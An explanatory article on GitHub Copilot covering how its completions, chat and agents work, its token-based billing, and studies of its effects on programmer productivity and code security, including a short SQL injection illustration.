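# GitHub Copilot: how it works, and what is known about its productivity, security and legality

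## What is GitHub Copilot, how does it work, and how has it changed since 2021?

GitHub Copilot is an AI programming assistant made by GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects for some 225 million users. It began in 2021 as a code editor add-on that suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. It now also answers questions in a chat window, reviews proposed changes and runs agents, which carry out a single instruction in many steps by planning, editing files, running commands and checking the results. GitHub built the first version with OpenAI, and Copilot used only OpenAI's models until late 2024, when GitHub added models from other companies. Researchers have disagreed about whether Copilot makes programmers faster and whether it makes their code less secure, and programmers have sued over the use of public code to train it.

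GitHub released a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021. At first it worked only in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free editor, but versions for other editors followed over the next nine months. GitHub put Copilot on general sale on 21 June 2022 at $10 a month or $100 a year, and made it free for verified students and maintainers of popular open-source projects.

Other companies sold AI code completion before Copilot. Tabnine built a product on OpenAI's GPT-2 model in 2019, and a start-up called Kite had about half a million monthly users when it shut down. Kite's founder wrote in 2022 that those users would not pay. The best reason to call Copilot the first mass-market AI coding assistant is that its users did. On its January 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 4.7 million paid subscribers, up 75% from a year earlier, which implies about 2.7 million at that time.

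The headline user counts are much larger but less informative. VectorShift, summarising Microsoft's October 2025 results, gives over 26 million Copilot users. By 29 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) was reporting 50 million. The company did not say how many had used Copilot in any given month, and a free plan has let anyone with a GitHub account become a user since December 2024.

### How Copilot completes a line of code

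A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Its developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the right token more probable.

OpenAI made Codex, the model behind the first Copilot, by fine-tuning its general-purpose model GPT-3, which means training it further on a narrower body of text. That text was source code, including 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories. In a July 2021 paper, OpenAI reported testing Codex on 164 small Python problems and checking every answer by running tests on it. Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt and GPT-3 solved none, so nearly all of the skill came from the added code. GitHub ran its own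 early check by removing the bodies of Python functions and having Copilot fill them in. Copilot got 43% right on the first try and 57% when allowed ten tries.

This example shows how Copilot produces a completion. A programmer working on a file of order calculations has just typed the description of a new function, and the cursor is on the empty line below it.

```python
from settings import VAT_RATE

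def total_with_vat(prices):
    """Return the sum of the prices, VAT included."""


print(total_with_vat([10, 20]))
```

In another tab the settings file is open, and it contains the line `VAT_RATE = 20  # per cent`.

When the programmer pauses typing, the Copilot extension collects the text before and after the cursor. It then searches the other open files for passages that share words with the code around the cursor. Here it picks the line in the settings file that mentions `VAT_RATE`. The extension combines these pieces into a prompt, a single text of limited length. The prompt contains the file's name, the line from the settings file as a comment, and the code before and after the cursor, with markers showing where the cursor is. If the material is too long, the extension drops the least relevant parts.

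The prompt goes to a model on a remote server, which predicts the most likely text for the gap, token by token. In this example, that would be something like `return sum(prices) * (1 + VAT_RATE / 100)`. Filters then check the result for some known insecure patterns and, if the user or employer has switched on the public-code filter, for matches with public code on GitHub. If the suggestion passes, it appears in grey at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. GitHub tracks the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept, as one measure of the tool's value.

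Copilot does not run the code at any point in this sequence. The completion is correct only if the prompt contained the necessary facts. If the settings file had been closed, nothing in the prompt would have indicated that the rate was a percentage, and `sum(prices) * (1 + VAT_RATE)` would have been just as plausible. That version calculates the total for a £30 order as £630 instead of £36.

The earliest Copilot was more exposed to such errors because it drew context only from the file the programmer was editing. GitHub's engineers reported in May 2023 that adding passages from neighbouring tabs raised acceptance of suggestions by 5%, and that using the text after the cursor as well as before it raised acceptance by 10%. Both gains came from a better prompt rather than from better prediction of the next token from the same text. This is one reason why studies of Copilot from 2021 and 2023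 examined rather different tools.

### From Codex to a choice of models

GitHub has changed the completion model several times, mostly without users having to do anything. In February 2023 it introduced an improved version of Codex, along with a small model inside the editor that predicts when a suggestion is likely to be unwelcome and withholds it. In July 2023 it replaced Codex with a newer, faster OpenAI model for completions. GPT-4o Copilot followed in early 2025. It was built for completions by further training a small general model on more than 275,000 public repositories. In October 2025 GitHub described another custom model and reported a 12% higher acceptance rate and 35% less delay. Delay matters more for completions than for chat because a suggestion is useless once the programmer has typed the line.

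Completions are also no longer limited to the cursor's position. In 2025, GitHub introduced next edit suggestions, which predict where the programmer will have to make the next change and what it will be. If someone renames `prices` to `net_prices` in the first line of the function above, Copilot can suggest the matching change further down.

Chat was a bigger departure, and its history is easy to muddle because GitHub announced it as part of something that never went on sale. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, GitHub presented "Copilot X", a vision of Copilot throughout a programmer's work. The announcement covered a chat window in the editor, automatic descriptions for pull requests (the proposed changes that others review before a project takes them in), answers drawn from documentation, help on the command line, and control by voice. GitHub shipped the pieces separately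 and under other names:

- Copilot Chat reached business customers as a test version in July 2023 and became generally available that December, by then running on GPT-4.
- Pull request summaries arrived in February 2024 in Copilot Enterprise, the most expensive plan at the time. So did a version of the documentation feature, which searched a company's own documents.
- The command-line helper became generally available in March 2024.
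- Voice control never became a Copilot product of its own.

Chat let programmers ask for help that didn't suit inline code completion, such as an explanation of an unfamiliar function, a set of tests, or the reason for an error message. They still had to apply the answer to their project and check it there.

At its Universe conference in October 2024, GitHub announced that it was adding Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and two of OpenAI's o1 reasoning models to Copilot. Users could then pick a quick model for a simple question and a slower one for a hard bug. Because "Copilot" no longer refers to a particular model, a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which model was used. Microsoft has since added models of its own. Microsoft says millions of developers have used its MAI-Code-1-Flash in Copilot, with higher acceptance and 10% lower median token use, but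 did not say which model it was compared with.

### Agents, and what they did to the price

GitHub announced agent mode on 6 February 2025 and a separate coding agent on 19 May 2025. Agent mode works in the editor while the programmer watches. When a user assigns the coding agent a task, it sets up its own development environment in the cloud and produces a draft pull request.

Both work in a loop. The model receives the instruction and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command, and outputs a request to use one of them. Ordinary software, known as the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then predicts the next step. An agent asked to make `total_with_vat` handle several countries might search the project for every use of the function, change the settings file, rewrite the calculation, run the tests, read a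 failure and correct it. Unlike completion, an agent can run the code it has written, but errors that no test covers can still go unnoticed.

The loop also uses many tokens, because each step sends the model everything that came before. Suppose the first call carries 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each later step adds 1,000. Forty steps then send 40 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 1.18 million tokens, compared with 10,000 for one chat question about the same code.

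GitHub used to ration Copilot's costlier models by counting "premium requests", regardless of how long each request ran. GitHub (2026) acknowledged, when it announced the end of this scheme, that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same. It said it had absorbed much of the rising cost itself. Before the announcement, it had already tightened limits on individual plans and paused new self-service sales of the Business plan.

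Since 1 June 2026, Copilot has charged for usage by tokens. It bills in AI credits, each worth one US cent, and the number of credits depends on the model and on the tokens sent, generated and reused. Completions and next edit suggestions don't use credits on any paid plan. Monthly subscribers switched immediately, while annual subscribers kept premium requests until their year ended. Users who have spent their allowance can no longer continue with a cheaper model, as they could before.

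The $10 plan, Copilot Pro, shows how this works out. As GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* sets out, it includes 1,000 base credits a month plus a "flex" allotment of 500, which GitHub may vary as the economics change. That makes $15 of model use for $10. Take an invented but plausible model price of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million generated:

- A chat question that sends 10,000 tokens and gets 500 back costs 3.75 credits. The month's allowance covers 400 of them.
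- The forty-step agent session, generating 500 tokens a step, costs 384 credits. The allowance covers three, and a fourth would run 36 credits over.
- If the model's provider charges a tenth of the price for text it has already processed, the same session falls to about 79 credits, and the allowance covers nineteen.

The third line matters because most of what an agent sends repeats what it has already sent. Real tasks can be much larger than this one. Unused credits expire at the end of the month. A subscriber who runs out can upgrade, set a budget for extra use, or wait until the first of the next month. Completions keep working in the meantime.

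The new metered billing raised revenue quickly. Microsoft said Copilot revenue "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter" in the three months to June 2026, although the new billing covered only the last of those months. In the following quarter, GitHub's agent features consumed more than twice as many credits, as Millward (2026) reported from the October call in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. This is good evidence that customers use the agents and pay for them, but it does not show whether the agents' work is worth the money.

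### Copilot after Universe 2026

By autumn 2026, much of Copilot's development had moved away from the editor. In June, GitHub (2026) presented a desktop application as a "control center" for agents, where one person can direct several at once. Each session works on its own isolated copy of the code, so parallel agents do not overwrite one another's files, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026). At Universe on 28 October, GitHub added projects to the application. In a project, the user describes a goal and supplies the material, and Copilot "runs as many agents as the work needs" (GitHub, 2026) before returning pull requests for review.

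At the same time, sessions became portable across devices. A programmer can start a cloud agent from a phone, redirect it from the editor and check on it in a browser, and the agent keeps working after the laptop is closed. In the same release, GitHub (2026) let agents operate desktop programs by clicking and typing.

The main announcement at Universe was Copilot Fusion, which chooses models for the user. The user sets a level of effort (Standard, High or Max), and Fusion decides how to handle each prompt. GitHub (2026) describes three patterns. In the first, one model does the whole job. In the second, a cheap model makes an attempt and another model judges it; if the attempt falls short, a stronger model starts afresh. In the third, one model writes a draft, another criticises it and the first revises it. GitHub bills each model used at its normal rate, less a temporary 30% discount for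 paying users. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that GitHub Enterprise customers can now use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription and pay only for credits.

The best recent comparison of Copilot with rival agents also comes from a test of Fusion. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems, ran Fusion Max on its Coding Agent Index, which gives equal weight to three tests. *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) compares the results with those of Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. The last column shows results for FrontierCode, the test that focuses on changes to a repository.

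| System | Overall score | Average cost per task | FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Fusion Max | 60 | $5.59 | 51 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 Max | about 62 | $11.42 | 56 |
| Devin Fusion | 62 | $8.00 | 54 |

Copilot performs slightly worse but costs much less. The saving is real, since Fusion used about half as many tokens as Claude Code. The overall score slightly overstates Fusion's performance, because Fusion led the group on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with a score of 71, but trailed both rivals on repository changes, which are closer to what most customers buy Copilot for. The 40% saving in time is GitHub's own figure, and the "up to 77%" saving in cost promoted by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is the largest difference in a separate test that GitHub ran itself. Even at Fusion's lower price, an average task from this benchmark would use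 559 credits before the discount, so the $10 plan's monthly allowance would cover two such tasks.

Copilot has an unusual relationship with these rivals because GitHub also sells their work. Fusion drew on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in that test, and since 2025 GitHub has let customers run other companies' agents, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Cognition's, on their repositories. GitHub earns something whichever agent they use. In July 2026 Microsoft said that one in three pull requests on GitHub "now involves an agent", and in October Constantin put the share started by agents at 40%. Both figures cover the whole platform, where every major coding agent runs, so neither measures the use of Copilot alone.

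The strongest models are increasingly limited to more expensive plans. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came to Copilot in November 2026, GitHub (2026) offered them on the Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. The cheapest of these for an individual is Pro+, at $39 a month.

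## Does Copilot make programmers more productive?

The best-known claim about Copilot is that programmers finish a task 55% faster with it. The best evidence from ordinary work suggests a smaller gain. Developers who adopted Copilot's completions in 2022 and 2023 finished about 26% more changes, give or take 20 percentage points. Neither figure measures the effect of agents on productivity.

### The experiment behind "55% faster"

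The claim comes from an experiment that Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on sale, they hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to it. Everyone had to write a simplified web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The program only had to read a request as text and return the right response as text, without using a network. A programmer finished when the code passed twelve tests, which everyone could see in advance. The pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

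Those who finished took 71.17 minutes on average with Copilot and 160.89 without it, so the Copilot group needed 55.8% less time. That is 2.26 times the speed, a bigger effect than "55% faster" suggests. Someone working 55.8% faster than the control group would have needed 103 minutes. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) from 21% to 89% less time, or 1.3 to 9 times the speed.

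The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remains after excluding the four slowest programmers, all of whom worked without Copilot. Dropouts are a bigger problem, because the people who finished are no longer two random groups. The published figures fit 35 finishers in each group, which would mean that 10 of the 45 people with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without it are missing from the averages. If the slowest people gave up, the experiment may have understated Copilot's benefit, but nobody knows how long the dropouts would have taken.

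The choice of task is a bigger limitation of the study than the dropouts. The task was short, fully specified and came with tests, and simple web servers are common in the public code Codex was trained on. Professional programmers spend much of their time on other work, such as understanding old code and working out what a customer wants. Peng and colleagues warned that the gain might differ for other tasks, and they did not examine code quality. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

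Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, found no clear time saving from Copilot. Their 24 participants, all but one of them students, each wrote one short Python program with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, the editor's ordinary completion tool. They averaged 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Five participants failed to finish within the 20-minute limit with Copilot, compared with two with IntelliSense. Three of those five had spent a long time debugging faulty code from Copilot. A study this small could easily miss a saving of 10 or 20%, but it would probably have detected one that halved everyone's time.

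### Copilot at work in companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on ordinary work. It analyses three experiments in which companies randomly chose which developers got access to Copilot first, and it counts the pull requests developers completed. The intervals below are calculated from its standard errors.

| Company | Developers | Experiment | Change in pull requests | 95% interval |
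|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | July to Dec 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | Sept to Oct 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. The combined figure gives more weight to more precise results, so nearly two-thirds of the weight goes to the result from Microsoft, which owns Copilot.

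These percentages apply to developers who started using Copilot because their employer offered it. Many did not accept the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. To estimate the gain per user, Cui and colleagues in effect divided the difference in output between invited and uninvited developers by the difference in the share of each group using Copilot. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, invited developers completed 3.9% more pull requests than the rest. The published estimates imply that the gap in use averaged about 18 percentage points over that period, so the gain per user was roughly 3.9 / 0.18 = 22%. The 27% in the table comes from a refined version of this calculation that gives more weight to the weeks when the gap in use was widest.

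The division magnifies the statistical noise as well as the estimated effect. The undivided figure is more useful to a manager who wants to know what happens after simply offering Copilot. It was 4.7% for Microsoft and Accenture together, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Take-up has since risen, so the figure for users is probably the better guide for a company where most people have the tool.

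Accenture abandoned a fourth experiment in 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants. Its estimate was 39% fewer pull requests with Copilot, but the margin of error was very large and the records of who had used Copilot were incomplete. Including this experiment lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

Newer and more junior developers seem to benefit most. At Microsoft, recent hires completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, and longer-serving staff 13% more. By rank, juniors completed 40% more and seniors 7% more. Neither difference between groups is statistically significant, although commits (saved sets of changes, smaller than a pull request) and builds (attempts to turn source code into a working program) show a similar pattern.

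Results on code quality differed between the companies. At Microsoft, the share of code that reviewers approved rose by about 10% relative to the earlier rate, whereas at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. The number of builds at Accenture also rose by 92%, so the number of successful builds could grow by more than half even though a larger share failed. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) cites an 84% increase in successful builds, a popular figure from GitHub's own study with Accenture, as a sign of better code, but a count of successes cannot show that without the number of failures.

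### Comparing engineers with themselves

By 2025 Copilot was so common at Microsoft that taking it away from a random group was no longer practical. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), all Microsoft employees, therefore followed 16,223 of the company's engineers for 43 weeks in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. They measured use as the total number of suggestions shown, suggestions accepted and prompts written. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks with 165 or more of these interactions than in weeks with none, after adjusting for time spent in the code editor and the browser. The increase was 21% in weeks of low use and 39% in weeks of moderate use.

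The study compares each engineer's weeks with one another, because heavy users of Copilot may differ from light users in other ways. They may be better programmers, for example, or have jobs that produce many small pull requests. Comparing engineers with themselves removes the effect of any traits that stay the same from week to week. The model also holds hours constant, since people who work longer in a busy week may both use Copilot more and finish more.

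Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations for the increase. Using Microsoft's AI assistant in Word, Excel and similar programs did not predict more pull requests, so a burst of general enthusiasm for AI is an unlikely cause. A deadline shared by the whole team should have raised teammates' output too, but their output rose by only 1 to 2%. Engineers were also not just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, since the increase was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files.

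The authors acknowledge that engineers may have had easier tasks or more motivation in the weeks when they used Copilot heavily, which the method cannot rule out. The measure of use is also a problem, because a week spent writing new code triggers more suggestions than an equally long week spent reading old code to find a bug, and probably produces more pull requests too. Suggestions and pull requests would therefore rise together even if every suggestion were useless, and time in the editor does not distinguish the two kinds of week.

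Even taken at face value, the 40.5% figure is higher than the average gain, because engineers did not use Copilot at all in about a third of the weeks. Weighting each level of use by how often it occurred gives an average of roughly 23%, close to the 26% from the company experiments.

### Who checks the extra code?

Someone has to review every pull request, so Copilot can save the author time but give a colleague more work. The problem is worst in open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change and a few experienced maintainers decide which changes to accept.

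GitHub first endorsed Copilot for only some programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others, such as R, which Codex could also write. Researchers can use this as a natural experiment, comparing the change in activity in supported languages with the change in unsupported ones. If commits rose by 10% in Python projects and 4% in R projects over the same months, the estimated effect of Copilot would be about 6%. This assumes that activity in both groups would have changed at the same rate without Copilot.

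Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, matched 1,187 Python packages with as many R packages and followed them from October 2019 to December 2022. In the 2026 version of the paper, they estimated that contributions increased by 37%, with estimates of 28 to 40% across their methods. Maintenance and refinement grew more than new features did, and the gap widened after GitHub upgraded the model in June 2022. They attribute the difference to the fact that existing code largely determines what the model needs to write, whereas someone must first decide what a new feature should be.

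Other estimates are far smaller. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) reports a gain of about 6% in merged pull requests per project, and finds that projects took about 8% longer to accept each one. The 37% figure is hard to attribute to Copilot alone because it is an average over all contributors, many of whom cannot have had Copilot, which was in limited preview for much of the period. If half of them used it and it caused the whole increase, the users' output would have had to rise by 74%.

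Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic result in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. They studied 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft, whose staff had early access to Copilot, from a year before the preview to a year after. Projects in supported languages gained 4.3% more pull requests and 17.7% more lines of code. The benefits went to less active contributors, and the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. The most active quarter reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework, measured by the number of commits added after submission. The researchers interpreted this as growing technical debt, meaning shortcuts that create extra maintenance work later.

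The extra reviewing is plausible, but the evidence does not support the paper's title for several reasons:

- Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot, only which languages people worked in.
- The additional reviewing amounts to about ten pull requests a year for each core developer, on top of 166. That is too little to explain the loss of more than 150 commits.
- Core developers' pull requests did not change significantly differently from other people's. They may have been packing the same work into fewer commits.
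- People who have just had an unusually busy year tend to be less busy in the next, and quiet contributors tend to become busier. Ranking contributors by their past commits builds this drift into the comparison, and the model as printed has no separate term to remove it.

The 2.4% increase in follow-up commits, the measure of rework, is also ambiguous. Lines of code grew faster than pull requests, making the average pull request about 13% larger, so reviewers may have asked for fewer corrections per line.

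Some evidence also suggests the opposite effect on workload. In a study that Xu and colleagues cite, Hoffmann and colleagues found that open-source developers with access to Copilot spent more of their time coding and less managing projects.

### Why the results disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A programmer who halves the time spent typing code, but types code for only a third of the day, saves a sixth of the day. A timed task, such as writing a web server, measures the time saved on coding, while a year's output at a company is closer to measuring the saving across the whole day. Estimated gains in other occupations are also smaller outside controlled trials. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of generative AI across many occupations and found gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials, 15 to 30% in workplace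 experiments and generally less in natural experiments.

The acceptance rate, the share of Copilot's suggestions that programmers accept, is one of the most common measures of productivity, but it is a poor measure of output. GitHub often cites it, and *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a paper based on GitHub's usage data, presents an average of 30% as "real productivity gains". A programmer can accept a suggestion and then delete it, or spend longer checking it than writing it would have taken. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that developers with less output before the experiment accepted slightly more suggestions than their colleagues did. Ziegler and colleagues found that the acceptance rate tracked how productive people felt better than any other measure of use they tried, according to the summary by Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) in *Developers' Experience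 with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*.

Programmers' impressions are also poor evidence of whether Copilot makes them more productive. Peng and colleagues asked both groups to estimate Copilot's benefit on the web-server task. Those who had used it and those who had only watched a one-minute video both gave an average estimate of 35%. In the study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot although it had not clearly saved them time. The benefits they liked were having a starting point and not having to search the web.

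The effect may also depend on the kind of code. *Vibe Coding*, a review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), includes a trial of other AI tools by the evaluation group METR in which developers took 19% longer. The review suggests that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse in mature projects, though it notes that nobody has designed a study to test this. The Copilot evidence does not fit this idea well, since Yeverechyahu and colleagues found the largest increases in maintenance of existing code, especially in the more active projects. But they counted contributions, not hours, so the idea and their findings could both be true.

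The findings on experience are more consistent. Junior staff at Microsoft and occasional contributors to open source both appear to have gained more than their senior colleagues, although neither result is certain. Microsoft or GitHub staff helped write the papers behind the 55%, 26% and 40% figures, which is a reason for caution, but the 37% estimate for open source came from university researchers, so the results do not depend simply on who ran the study.

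The version of Copilot tested is the hardest difference between the studies to account for. Peng and colleagues, Vaithilingam and colleagues and Cui and colleagues all tested completions, and the data in the two language comparisons end in 2022, before Copilot had a chat window. Heilman and colleagues cover most of 2025, but they combine every use of Copilot in the editor and leave out the command-line version, so their result doesn't show the separate effects of completions, chat and agents. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) separated completions from chat in an experiment at the software company SAP. Moderate use of either shortened small programming and office tasks, and combining them reduced the benefit, but the experiment included only 22 developers, so these findings are only suggestive.

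Agents also make pull request counts, which most of the workplace evidence depends on, a less reliable measure of productivity. A pull request used to represent a fairly stable amount of a developer's work, but a developer using agents can open ten in an afternoon without writing or even reading the code. That would count as a large gain even if reviewing the code took up much of other developers' time or the code contained a security flaw.

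## Is the code that Copilot writes secure?

Copilot does not reliably write secure code. In the best-known test, about 40% of the programs it completed contained a security weakness, but the researchers had chosen tasks in which such mistakes are easy to make. A later study of real projects found weaknesses in 27% of files containing code that developers credited to Copilot or a similar tool. Neither figure shows that Copilot writes less secure code than people do, and experiments comparing programmers with and without an AI assistant have had conflicting results. All these studies tested tools from 2021 to 2023.

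### Why a model repeats insecure code

Security flaws are easy to miss because the program works normally until someone attacks it. Suppose a web shop looks up a customer's orders by email address. A programmer could write the database query in either of these ways:

```python
# Open to injection
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '{email}'")

# Safe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = %s", (email,))
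```

The first version inserts the visitor's text directly into the database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more database code can change the command, for instance to make it return every customer's orders. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the command is written in. The second version sends the command and the address separately, so the database treats anything the visitor types as data. Both versions return the same orders for a normal address, so both would pass an ordinary test.

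Copilot's model predicts likely code, whether or not it is safe, and the public code it learned from contains many queries like the first one. Some of the insecure code was good practice when programmers wrote it. They once protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can now break easily, and the old code is still online.

A model can also repeat secrets that programmers left in their code. In one experiment, researchers found more than 2,000 passwords and similar credentials in code that Copilot generated, according to Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, whose own study is discussed below.

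### The test behind the 40% figure

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) ran the first systematic test of Copilot's security, using the technical preview. They started from the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses listed by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues them. They left out seven, mostly because nobody could judge them from a single file, and wrote three unfinished programs for each of the other 18. Each program was safe as it stood but stopped where an obvious continuation could introduce the weakness.

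The researchers asked Copilot for 25 completions of each program and discarded duplicates and code that would not compile. They checked most of the rest with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding flaws in source code, and the remainder by hand. They looked only for the weakness each program was designed to invite, and counted it only when it was definitely there. A completion with some other flaw counted as safe, so the results may understate how many completions were flawed. They did not check whether the code worked correctly.

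Of the 1,084 programs in this part of the study, 44% were vulnerable. One smaller part varied the wording of a single database task, and another tested Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Across all three parts, Copilot wrote 1,689 programs for 89 scenarios, and about 40% were vulnerable. Its top suggestions, which a hurried programmer is most likely to accept, were hardly safer, with 39% vulnerable.

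The rate of vulnerable code depended heavily on the type of weakness. Only 19% of completions let an attacker plant code in a web page, and none of the top suggestions did. But 60% let a user reach files outside the permitted folder, including the top suggestion in all three scenarios. In C, 58 of 66 programs used memory without first checking whether the request for it had succeeded.

The code already in the file had an even larger effect. On a standard database task, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection. That fell to none of 18 when the researchers added a separate, safely written database function above the gap Copilot had to fill, and rose to 17 of 18 when the added function was unsafe. A comment asking for the code to be written "in a secure manner" did not help, as 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable, though the difference of four from the original task could easily be chance.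 A team with an insecure codebase can therefore expect less secure suggestions than a team with a secure one.

50% of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% in Python and 28% in Verilog. These rates are a poor measure of how well Copilot writes each language, because it often failed to produce valid Verilog and the weaknesses tested were different. Many of the C scenarios concerned memory errors that Python mostly prevents.

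Pearce and colleagues chose scenarios that invite mistakes, so their 40% figure does not estimate how much of Copilot's everyday output is insecure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports that another team found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to the 164 small Python problems that OpenAI had used to test Codex. Those problems offer few opportunities for a security mistake, so 2% is no better as a general estimate. Pearce and colleagues also did not test human programmers on the same scenarios, and GitHub has long since replaced the model they tested.

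### Did a newer version do better?

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python scenarios with a later version of Copilot, 1.77.9225, and reported that the share of vulnerable programs had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. The starting figure should be 38.4%, because the paper's table lists one vulnerable program for a scenario in which Pearce and colleagues counted eleven.

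Correcting that error makes the improvement look larger, but most of it comes from two of the twelve weaknesses:

| Weakness | Vulnerable in 2021 | Vulnerable in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords written into the code | 23 of 65 | 0 of 47 |
| Poorly protected passwords | 40 of 61 | 3 of 46 |
| The other ten combined | 156 of 445 (35%) | 109 of 318 (34%) |
| All twelve | 219 of 571 (38%) | 112 of 411 (27%) |

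In both of these cases, the researchers had also changed how they judged the code. They had to replace the original CodeQL check for passwords written into the code because it no longer worked with the current version of CodeQL. For poorly protected passwords, Pearce and colleagues had counted outdated methods such as MD5 as a flaw, whereas Majdinasab and colleagues did not consider the strength of the method. Some of the improvement is probably real, since Majdinasab and colleagues also noted that Copilot's top suggestions protected passwords better than before. But the replication is weak evidence that Copilot had become safer overall.

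Among the other ten weaknesses, improvements and setbacks roughly cancelled out. The share of vulnerable database queries fell from 58% to 44%, while unsafe loading of data in the YAML format rose from 29% to 61%. Each weakness had so few scenarios that these changes could depend on the particular tasks.

### Is Copilot worse than a human programmer?

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) tested Copilot on 153 security flaws that people had introduced into real C and C++ projects. For each flaw, the researchers deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, then asked Copilot to continue. Copilot reproduced the original flaw in 51 cases (33%) and wrote the eventual fix in 39 (25%). In the other 63, it wrote other code, which the researchers did not check for flaws.

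"Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?" concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. The study's design cannot support that conclusion, because it included only cases where a human had already introduced a vulnerability. A second programmer given the same unfinished files would also have avoided many of the mistakes. A fair comparison would need cases chosen without knowing whether the human had introduced a vulnerability.

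Copilot's training data may also have included fixes for these flaws, which became public between 2017 and 2019. Asare and colleagues could not check this, but they thought memorisation was unlikely to explain much, since GitHub had reported that Copilot rarely copies long passages. The study does show that Copilot often repeats known mistakes in real code. When it produced either the old flaw or its fix, it produced the flaw 57% of the time.

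A better way to compare Copilot with humans is to give some programmers an assistant and others none. The two best-known experiments of this kind used assistants that the researchers had built on OpenAI's Codex models, so they are evidence about Copilot's early technology rather than the product itself.

In *Lost at C*, 58 students had two weeks to write functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are common and often dangerous. Half of the students, chosen at random, had an assistant that completed code in the editor much as Copilot did. Three of the researchers then read all the code to look for flaws, without knowing who had used the assistant.

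On average, the assisted students' code had up to 22% fewer severe flaws per line, depending on which functions were counted. The researchers tested whether the assistant could have raised the rate by more than 10%, a limit borrowed from medical trials. They ruled this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that also passed the basic tests narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06). Students wrote 60% of the lines and introduced 63% of the flaws, so flaws were about as common in the assistant's code as in their own.

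Counting flaws per line leaves out the effect of writing more code. The assisted students completed 204 functions that compiled, containing 451 severe flaws, while the same number of unassisted students completed 139, containing 290. The assisted students' code had only about 6% more flaws per function, but 56% more in total. The total also matters to a company that uses Copilot to produce more software, because someone has to find and fix every flaw. The experiment's main weakness is that only 58 of the 105 people who signed up submitted code that the researchers could analyse, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

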